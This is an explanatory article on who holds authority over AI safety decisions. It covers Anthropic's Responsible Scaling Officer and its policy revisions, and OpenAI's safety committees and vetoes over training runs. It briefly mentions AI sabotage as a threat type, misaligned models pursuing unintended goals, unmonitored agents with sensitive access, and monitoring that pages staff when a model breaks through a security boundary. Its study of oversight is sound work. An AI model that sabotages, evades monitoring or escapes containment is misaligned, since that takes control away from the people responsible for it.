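# Responsible scaling officers and named safety roles at AI developers

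## What does it mean to be responsible for an AI safety decision?

A responsible scaling officer is a staff member at an AI company who is accountable for how the company handles the most severe risks from its models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the title for the person who implements its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that the company first issued in September 2023. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees safety and security decisions. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to assigning such duties. Outsiders can learn little from a title alone, because people with similar titles can hold very different powers.

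The decision whether to release a new model involves people in several roles. Evaluators test what the model can do, such as whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Safeguards staff build the filters and monitoring that should stop such misuse, and estimate how well they will work. Product leads have customers waiting and a target release date. The chief executive weighs all this, and the board of directors, which supervises the chief executive, may hear of the decision before or after it takes effect.

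Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one process for making these decisions. In-house experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risks of the company's models. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release plans may follow. They ordinarily tell the board afterwards, as well as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of the board.

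In everyday use, the word "responsible" covers at least four things. Responsibility in the narrow sense is a duty to see that something gets done. Authority is the power to approve, delay or block a decision and have others carry out that choice. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is exposure to legal penalties or damages.

A person can easily have responsibility, authority, accountability or legal liability without having the others. An evaluator responsible for testing a model for weapons knowledge may report an alarming result but have no authority to stop the release. A founder who controls the votes that elect the board has plenty of authority but is accountable to almost no one. A safety officer may have to answer to angry directors for a launch the officer had no power to stop. A court can order a company to pay damages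 while everyone who worked on the release keeps their job.

Delegation transfers work and sometimes power, but the duty stays with whoever delegated it. Bank regulators have dealt with these separations for longer than AI companies have. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of international guidelines for banks, says that a board may delegate some of its functions to committees but remains responsible for them.

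### The problem of many hands

When a release goes badly wrong, an investigator will probably find that many people contributed and that no one was solely responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual answers, blaming the person in charge and blaming the whole group, both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

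Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that much of the difficulty in assigning responsibility comes from accepting excuses too readily. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because it would also excuse every replacement, leaving no one responsible. Ignorance is no excuse when the person ought to have known. An executive can be responsible for a team's error without having foreseen that particular error if errors of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. People who say "I had no choice" usually had choices but disliked them.

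AI companies can make an argument similar to the excuse about replacements. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, reasoning that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be right as a forecast of total risk, but it does not settle who is responsible for the models Anthropic itself releases.

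Thompson conceded that judging individuals has a limit, because the harm from a large disaster can exceed what the sum of personal faults would account for. His remedy was to appoint particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and fix its defects or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, he wrote, "we will know whom to blame", even when many people contributed to the disaster. He noted the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine because the best knowledge of an organisation tends to come from friends inside it.

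Thompson's argument for an overseer is probably the best philosophical case for a named safety role, but it supports a slightly different role from the one AI companies have created. Thompson's overseer is responsible for how decisions are made, while an officer who signs off on individual releases is another participant in each decision.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, question whether the gap is real. They replied to Thompson and others that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick" and result mainly from a faulty method of analysis. Even if they are right in principle, someone still has to identify the individuals responsible, and investigators often have reasons not to. The US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would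 have blown the commission apart". Thompson thought this restraint had serious drawbacks, because an account that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for the next people in their jobs.

### When several people check

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to assign blame for any harm that follows. Involving many people can also make harm more likely, because each person feels less duty to act when others could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

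The classic experiment is in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were recordings. One voice then began to choke and stammer that he was having a seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out how anyone else was responding. Of the students who believed they alone could hear, 85 percent reported the emergency before the victim's voice cut out, and the average response took 52 seconds. With one other supposed listener, the share was 62 percent and the average time 93 seconds. With four others, it was 31 percent and 166 seconds. The groups had only 13, 26 and 13 students, respectively.

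Darley and Latané offered three reasons why people are less likely to help when others are present. Onlookers share the duty to help, they share the blame for not helping, and when they cannot see one another, each can suppose that "somebody else must be doing something". The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

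The victim needs only one onlooker to help. If each of *n* onlookers helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With five listeners at 31 percent each, that chance is about 84 percent by the end of the seizure, compared with 85 percent for one listener who thinks they are alone, so the four extra people did not improve the victim's chances. Earlier in the seizure, they lowered them. At 45 seconds, a lone listener had about an even chance of having fetched help, while Darley and Latané put the chance with five listeners at zero.

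Later research supported the bystander effect but found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, with a weaker effect in emergencies that people saw as dangerous. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 90.9 percent of the time, and the odds that someone would rose with each additional bystander. A person may therefore be less likely to help when others are present, even though someone in the group usually does.

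People who witness a street fight can see it and each other, while staff reviewing a model often have only a document and a list of names. Their situation is a little closer to the intercom experiment, and experiments on double-checking are closer still. Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system, and expected no feedback on their own performance, caught 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The combined team did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, their effort no longer dropped and teams did better than individuals.

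In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had pairs of people search simulated mammograms, one person after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching than first inspectors did. Pairs still found about six of nine targets in the last round, while people working alone found about three. When second inspectors could not see the earlier marks, Cymek found no loss of effort.

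So a second check is usually worth having, and worth more when someone will see the checker's work. None of these experiments involved an AI company or a judgment as open-ended as whether a model is safe to release, so the comparison is limited. Still, they give a reason to record which person examined which risk, rather than noting that "the safety team" reviewed the model.

### Safety frameworks, boards and the three lines

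AI developers set out much of this division of work in a safety framework, which contains their published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. A framework typically describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous and pairs them with protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company's plan for such models includes filters on dangerous requests, tighter rules on who gets unfiltered access, and security against model theft. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists what signatories of the EU code must put in their frameworks, including when they will run tests, criteria for acceptable risk, and a clear assignment of responsibilities.

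A framework leaves a great deal to judgment. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and it admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Somebody has to decide whether the argument is strong enough, and when the written rule is this open, that person's judgment makes up a good part of the company's safety policy.

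The person responsible for an AI safety decision may be an executive or a board member. Executives run the company from day to day. The board supervises them and can replace the chief executive, which in principle gives it final authority over any release. In practice, directors without management jobs work part-time and get most of their information from the executives.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett suggested that AI developers adopt the three lines model used in banking and other industries. The model divides risk work between those who run an activity, those who monitor its risks, and those who audit both.

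In an AI company, the managers and research leads who build the models are the first line of defense and are responsible for the risks their work creates. Above them, one senior executive, such as the chief technology officer, has ultimate responsibility. Schuett advised against splitting this responsibility between executives because that can dilute it. Risk managers and compliance staff are the second line. They bring expertise the builders lack and challenge what the builders do. Internal auditors, the third line, check everyone else's work and report directly to the board. This gives part-time directors an ally inside the company who does not answer to the executives.

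The model's main attraction for the release decision is that it exposes gaps in risk coverage. Schuett gives the example of two teams that each wrongly assume the other is covering a risk, a case of diffusion of responsibility. Evaluators and safeguards staff might each assume that the other group had tested the filters against determined attackers. Writing down who owns the risk removes that excuse, and an auditor has a reason to look for risks that nobody owns.

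Critics of the model, several of whom Schuett cites, argue that extra lines can create the problem they are meant to solve, because with several people in charge "no one really is". Risk staff may also see only what the builders choose to show them, or work so closely with the people earning the money that they come to share their appetite for risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. As of 2022, he also found no sign in public documents that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it.

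An officer who approves releases fits the scheme awkwardly. Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it makes the decisions and in the second if it only advises. By that test, the officer belongs in the first line with the people running the activity, whatever the job title, and someone else needs to check the officer's work.

### Six questions to ask of any role

The following questions apply these distinctions to a particular job. The Basel Committee's banking guidelines are a useful comparison for several of them because they specify what a chief risk officer, the executive in charge of a bank's risk management, should have.

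1. Is the holder publicly named? A company can publish the title and keep the person's identity to itself. Outsiders then know that an office exists, but cannot ask its holder anything or notice when the holder leaves.

2. What may they approve or block? Advising, approving and vetoing are different powers. Some banks let the chief risk officer veto a loan but not approve one, because an officer who has approved it is badly placed to criticise it later.

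3. Who can overrule or remove them? A veto is worth little if the chief executive can dismiss the person who uses it. The Basel Committee wants the board or its risk committee to approve any dismissal of a chief risk officer, and the bank to disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

4. Are they separate from the work they judge? In banking the chief risk officer should have no responsibility for earning revenue and, in principle, no second executive job. Thompson's warning applies here as well: someone kept at a great distance from the work may not understand it.

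5. What information and resources do they get? This covers raw test results as well as summaries, enough skilled staff to question them, and a budget that the people under review do not control. The Basel Committee adds the right to meet the board without executives in the room.

6. What follows if they err? The answer might be a difficult meeting, the loss of a bonus or a job, a legal penalty, or nothing. It also depends on what counts as an error. An officer who blocks a safe model costs the company money that everyone can see, while one who approves a dangerous model may be lucky for years.

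## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was the first of its kind from an AI company, and eleven other companies had published one by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has rewritten the policy twice since then, changing the officer's job each time.

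### The six duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, lists six duties and leaves room for more. The officer:

1. proposes updates to the policy when needed;
2. approves decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to see that they fit the policy;
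4. oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
5. receives and deals with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
6. makes judgment calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

The officer has the power to approve only decisions about models. The officer also checks contracts, but the policy does not require the officer's consent for a deal. The check can still be useful, because a partnership that promised a customer early access to a model would put pressure on a later safety decision.

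The duty on resources is similarly open-ended, since Anthropic commits to no minimum budget or headcount for safety work. Williams and Freund thought it could, at fairly low cost, have promised minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety targets. Without such a minimum, an officer who thinks a team is too small has to argue for more staff, as any other executive would.

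The officer has more influence over the rules themselves. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

Proposing rules and interpreting them can be hard to separate, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. Anthropic treats a model as crossing this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. Internal discussion raised a hard case: AI tools could be speeding up research enormously while overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. In July 2026 Anthropic amended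 the policy to exclude this case and conceded that the threshold had been difficult to define. The definition matters because Anthropic may have to bring in an outside reviewer if a model crosses the threshold.

### The path of a Risk Report

Anthropic describes the approval duty in most detail for the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The August 2026 report covered the models in use on July 15, including two used only inside Anthropic. Anthropic described one of them, "Model 2", as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and had no plans to release it, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

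For each type of threat, such as weapons production or sabotage by an AI system, the experts who draft the report present the test results and safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. They must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. They must also review decisions to use new models internally, and any safeguards that changed or lapsed, since the last report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the August report disclosed an episode in which unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. He was sceptical of the reports at first but came to think that Anthropic was revealing a good deal it could have kept to itself.

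When colleagues criticise the draft, Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may revise the report in response but do not have to. The internal comments go with the report to the chief executive and the officer, and later to the board and the LTBT, so an objection that the drafters reject can still reach the directors. The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's model. Mowshowitz noted that this review raises one of his own worries, that a company which knows what it will measure tends to optimise for that measure.

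The chief executive and the officer then make the final decision. Readers of the public version may learn little about how they weighed the matter. The contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, places the overall assessment, the weighing of risks against benefits and the review of earlier decisions all on page 91. About four pages on the benefits of Anthropic's work come before them, and most of the rest of the report is evidence about particular threats.

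The two executives must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), all employees with regular clearance were also to receive the full report. Since July, the company has promised the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It explained that some information relevant to the risk assessment is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version was misleading, although 200 is still a large number.

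Outside review, when it happens, normally comes after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published its findings in May, more than two months after the report came out. It issued one review of the section as first received and another that took account of planned changes, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match. A reviewer can therefore get a Risk Report corrected, but the correction may come well after the approval.

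Anthropic does not hold model releases for this procedure, and may launch several models between two Risk Reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model, it does so within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The officer still has a general duty to approve relevant decisions in these cases, but Anthropic has not set out the same sequence of drafting, criticism and notification for them. The Risk Report procedure therefore does not reliably show how much scrutiny any single launch receives.

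### When the argument rests on competitors

Approval from the chief executive and the officer is not enough if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. "Marginal risk analysis" is Anthropic's term for an argument that releasing its own model adds little to the danger, given what rival models can already do. For example, Anthropic could make this argument about a model that would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, if rival models already give almost as much.

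The rule addresses a developer's temptation to justify its own risks by pointing to a less careful rival. Almost any developer can find one, and the comparison becomes more convenient as the developer's model becomes more dangerous. Williams and Freund warned that a company in this position has an incentive to argue that its marginal contribution is small "even when it wasn't". Directors and trustees who did not build the model are at least somewhat better placed to doubt the comparison.

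Anthropic must also publish more if it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and relies even partly on the comparison. In the report, it must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and discuss the benefits of carrying on and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The phrase "major role" is the weak point, because the policy names no one to decide whether a case relies on competitors partly, which requires the extra disclosure, or heavily, which requires the extra approval. The officer interprets the policy and shares the final decision on reports, so the officer and the chief executive will probably be the first to decide whether they need anyone else's approval. The board and the LTBT receive the report afterwards and could object to their decision.

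### From required safeguards to weighing risks

The 2023 policy gave the officer a more definite rule to apply. It set out "AI Safety Levels", packages of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, expanded the officer's duties and added internal criticism of the assessments. It also dropped the idea of having the board approve particular tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. That was sensible on technical grounds, and it moved detailed judgments from the board towards staff.

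Anthropic rewrote the policy after a review of the policy's first year found several small breaches. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the risk from these lapses as minimal. The company concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make the policy more flexible.

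In the same month, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the promise to pause, still describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The officer mainly had to decide whether the safeguards required for a given model were in place. If they were not, Anthropic had to delay the model or reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until the safeguards were ready.

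The policy had always allowed exceptions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund found that version 2.0 made this exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, provided it also pressed the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was binding.

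Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic kept the officer, its existing safeguards and the joint decision with the chief executive, but the two must now decide whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. They can approve a high-risk model as long as the Risk Report discloses the risk and gives reasons for accepting it.

Anthropic must still delay in some cases. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. In April 2026 the company clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances. The officer can therefore still argue for a pause, but in most cases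 can no longer cite a rule that requires one.

### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's central worry was about letting the least careful developers set the pace, but it also had practical reasons for revising the policy. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons requests, but said the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

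The strictest safeguards were also a problem. RAND, a research institute, has described a level of security that would stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers, but judged it not currently possible. A company that promised such protection would have had to break its promise, stop work, or define the requirement loosely enough to meet it. Anthropic considered loose definitions and rejected them as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

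Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the change, explained it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but granted that readers could easily have got a different impression.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. Their main objection was that breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high, and that the company will proceed anyway, is unlikely to cause the same reaction. A pause would also have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses most of its redactions. They later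 came to a more favourable view, because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

Mowshowitz is more critical of flexible rules. Writing about the August report, he expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or find another way around it. He wanted companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count, "because that is what commitments are for". He accepted that rules sometimes need loosening, but thought companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen them when a decision is pending.

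On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to make the case. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which did part of what crossing the threshold would have required.

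Losing a fixed rule probably matters more to the officer than losing any particular threshold. An officer who refuses approval because a required safeguard is missing only has to show that it is missing, while one who refuses because the risks outweigh the benefits has to persuade the chief executive, often with ambiguous test results. The change also helps an honest officer, because nobody has to pretend that a threshold is still far away in order to avoid an impossible requirement.

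### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach under their own names or anonymously. Under the earlier system, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had approved many of the decisions that staff might want to complain about. Staff can now choose among recipients who include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

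The company commits to investigate reports promptly, to take proportionate corrective action if it finds a breach, and to keep a record. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and can choose to tell the public as well.

Anthropic released an updated noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy to staff in February 2026 and published it on March 24. Anthropic says it added more channels for reports, gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, and changed the wording to match version 3.0. The informal route may be the most useful change, because an employee who is unsure what a flexible rule means is more likely to ask a question than to accuse a colleague.

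Anthropic forbids retaliation against anyone who makes a report. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising an employer, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

The system covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI industry whistleblowers, pointed out that Anthropic handles other misconduct and legal violations under separate policies, which it had not published. Outside research partners and organisations that test the models can apparently also use the system.

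The rewrite narrowed what counts as a breach. Anthropic describes its Roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one is not a violation. Going ahead without the board's approval would be a violation if a comparison with competitors had played a major role in the decision. Many disputes could depend on such wording, which the officer interprets. A complaint about the officer's "conduct" is guaranteed to reach a board member, but a complaint about how the officer reads a clause may not count as one.

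About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers could find that the officer had skipped a required step, but they do not assess whether the officer made a good decision.

### Answers to the six questions

1. Is the holder publicly named? The public knows of McCandlish and Kaplan. Version 3.4 gives the title without a name. Anthropic's published changelogs up to July 2026 announce no successor to Kaplan, so he probably still holds the post, but they do not confirm it.

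2. What may they approve or block? The officer and the chief executive approve Risk Reports and the plans that depend on them. On a plain reading both have to agree, so either can hold up a plan by refusing. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer does have one power to act alone. When a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The officer can make that finding without the chief executive's agreement, as can the board or the LTBT.

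3. Who can overrule or remove them? The policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer, and none of the protections that the Basel Committee recommends for a bank's chief risk officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, a refusal lasts only as long as the chief executive tolerates it. The board and the LTBT can refuse approval when the case depends heavily on competitors' models, and they hold wider powers over the company's leadership.

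4. Are they separate from the work they judge? No. Both known holders combined the post with a senior technical or scientific job at the company they co-founded. Anthropic requires more distance from its outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there.

5. What information and resources do they get? The officer sees the full report with colleagues' criticisms and has a say in whether safety work gets enough resources, though Anthropic specifies no separate staff or budget for the office. The evidence itself is getting weaker. In August 2026 Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because, as Axios quoted from the report, its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

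6. What follows if they err? The policy sets no penalty for an officer who makes a poor judgment. A confirmed breach leads to corrective action of the company's choosing and, if it is serious enough, a report to the board. An officer who follows every step and approves a dangerous model has not broken the policy.

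## Who decides at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers?

At OpenAI, a staff committee recommends safeguards against the most severe risks, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final decision with the chief executive. Other large developers also tend to leave the final decision to senior executives, and most publish less about who advises them.

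### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI promised to set up a Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a beta from December 2023. Under the second version, from April 2025, the group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs.

Safeguards become compulsory at two thresholds. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also protect against the risks of developing it, even if the company has no plans to release it. The group's advice matters most in judging whether the risks have been sufficiently reduced.

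Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, can reject that advice or decide without waiting for the group. A member who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore cannot hold up the release by refusing to sign, whereas Anthropic's officer apparently can. The group has influence because overruling it is awkward, since the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and may ask why the chief executive ignored a warning.

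OpenAI has said little about who is in the group. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year employee, and that its leadership rotated in one-year terms. A spokesperson described Agarwal as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgments about which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI's framework, published the same week, did not list the members. A one-year term starting then would have ended by spring 2026, and OpenAI's later governance framework mentions the group without naming a chair.

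The secrecy seems to have extended to OpenAI's own staff. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but staff without that information would struggle to notice a broken commitment.

### The head of preparedness

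OpenAI's closest equivalent to a responsible scaling officer has been its head of preparedness, who led the team that tracked catastrophic risks. At least three people have held the job since 2023, and two left it without a public announcement from OpenAI.

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, was OpenAI's first head of preparedness. OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 and became what he described as an intern on a healthcare team. By then OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

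Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised the post again in December 2025 with a salary of about $550,000. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

OpenAI changed its lines of authority again that summer, when it merged its safety and research teams. Johannes Heidecke, who ran the broader safety systems organisation, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. According to the Substack commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*,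 Glaese reports to Chen, who explained the change in his memo by saying that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence".

In terms of the three lines model, the merger moved part of OpenAI's second line into the first. A reasonable argument for it is that safety staff who work alongside researchers may see a problem months before a release, when it is easier to fix. The drawback is that the people who judge a model then answer to an executive whose main job is producing models.

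In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks. Constantin worried that no single team had an overview of all the risks any longer, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one. The statement did not mention Scandinaro or a head of preparedness, so it is unclear how much of that job remained.

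### Responsibility without names

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps heavily with the Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document's section on the allocation of responsibility assigns it to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk, the EU's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

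Job titles appear in OpenAI's framework only in the rules for changing it. These rules allow proposals from the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and other executive leaders. The legal department runs the process. Important changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish directors "for oversight". OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of an update.

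OpenAI is more specific about the reasoning behind a release than about who approves it. Drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, it writes down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that conclusion. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. When the remaining risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI does not say there who approves it. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

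Naming a subsidiary helps a regulator know which company to pursue. It helps much less with the problem of many hands, because it does not identify the employee who judged a safeguard good enough.

### Vetoes over training runs

The Preparedness Framework dealt mainly with releases, but by 2026 some of the most worrying events at OpenAI were happening before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company said its approach had to extend beyond the existing framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical.

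OpenAI also described a rule for emergencies. If automated monitoring finds that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This gives the decision to the staff on call, who do not have to persuade the chief executive first.

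On September 28 OpenAI published broader guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI wrote that companies should not continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

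The guidelines divide the review among several people. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the sequence:

1. The training team prepares a case covering the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
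3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.

Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. OpenAI should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

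The dissent report is a good design because one identifiable person has the job of finding fault and can expect a reply. In the experiments on double-checking, people tended to keep up their effort under those conditions. The individual vetoes are a bigger change. A head of safety who can veto training has more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group, because leadership can reject the group's advice on a release.

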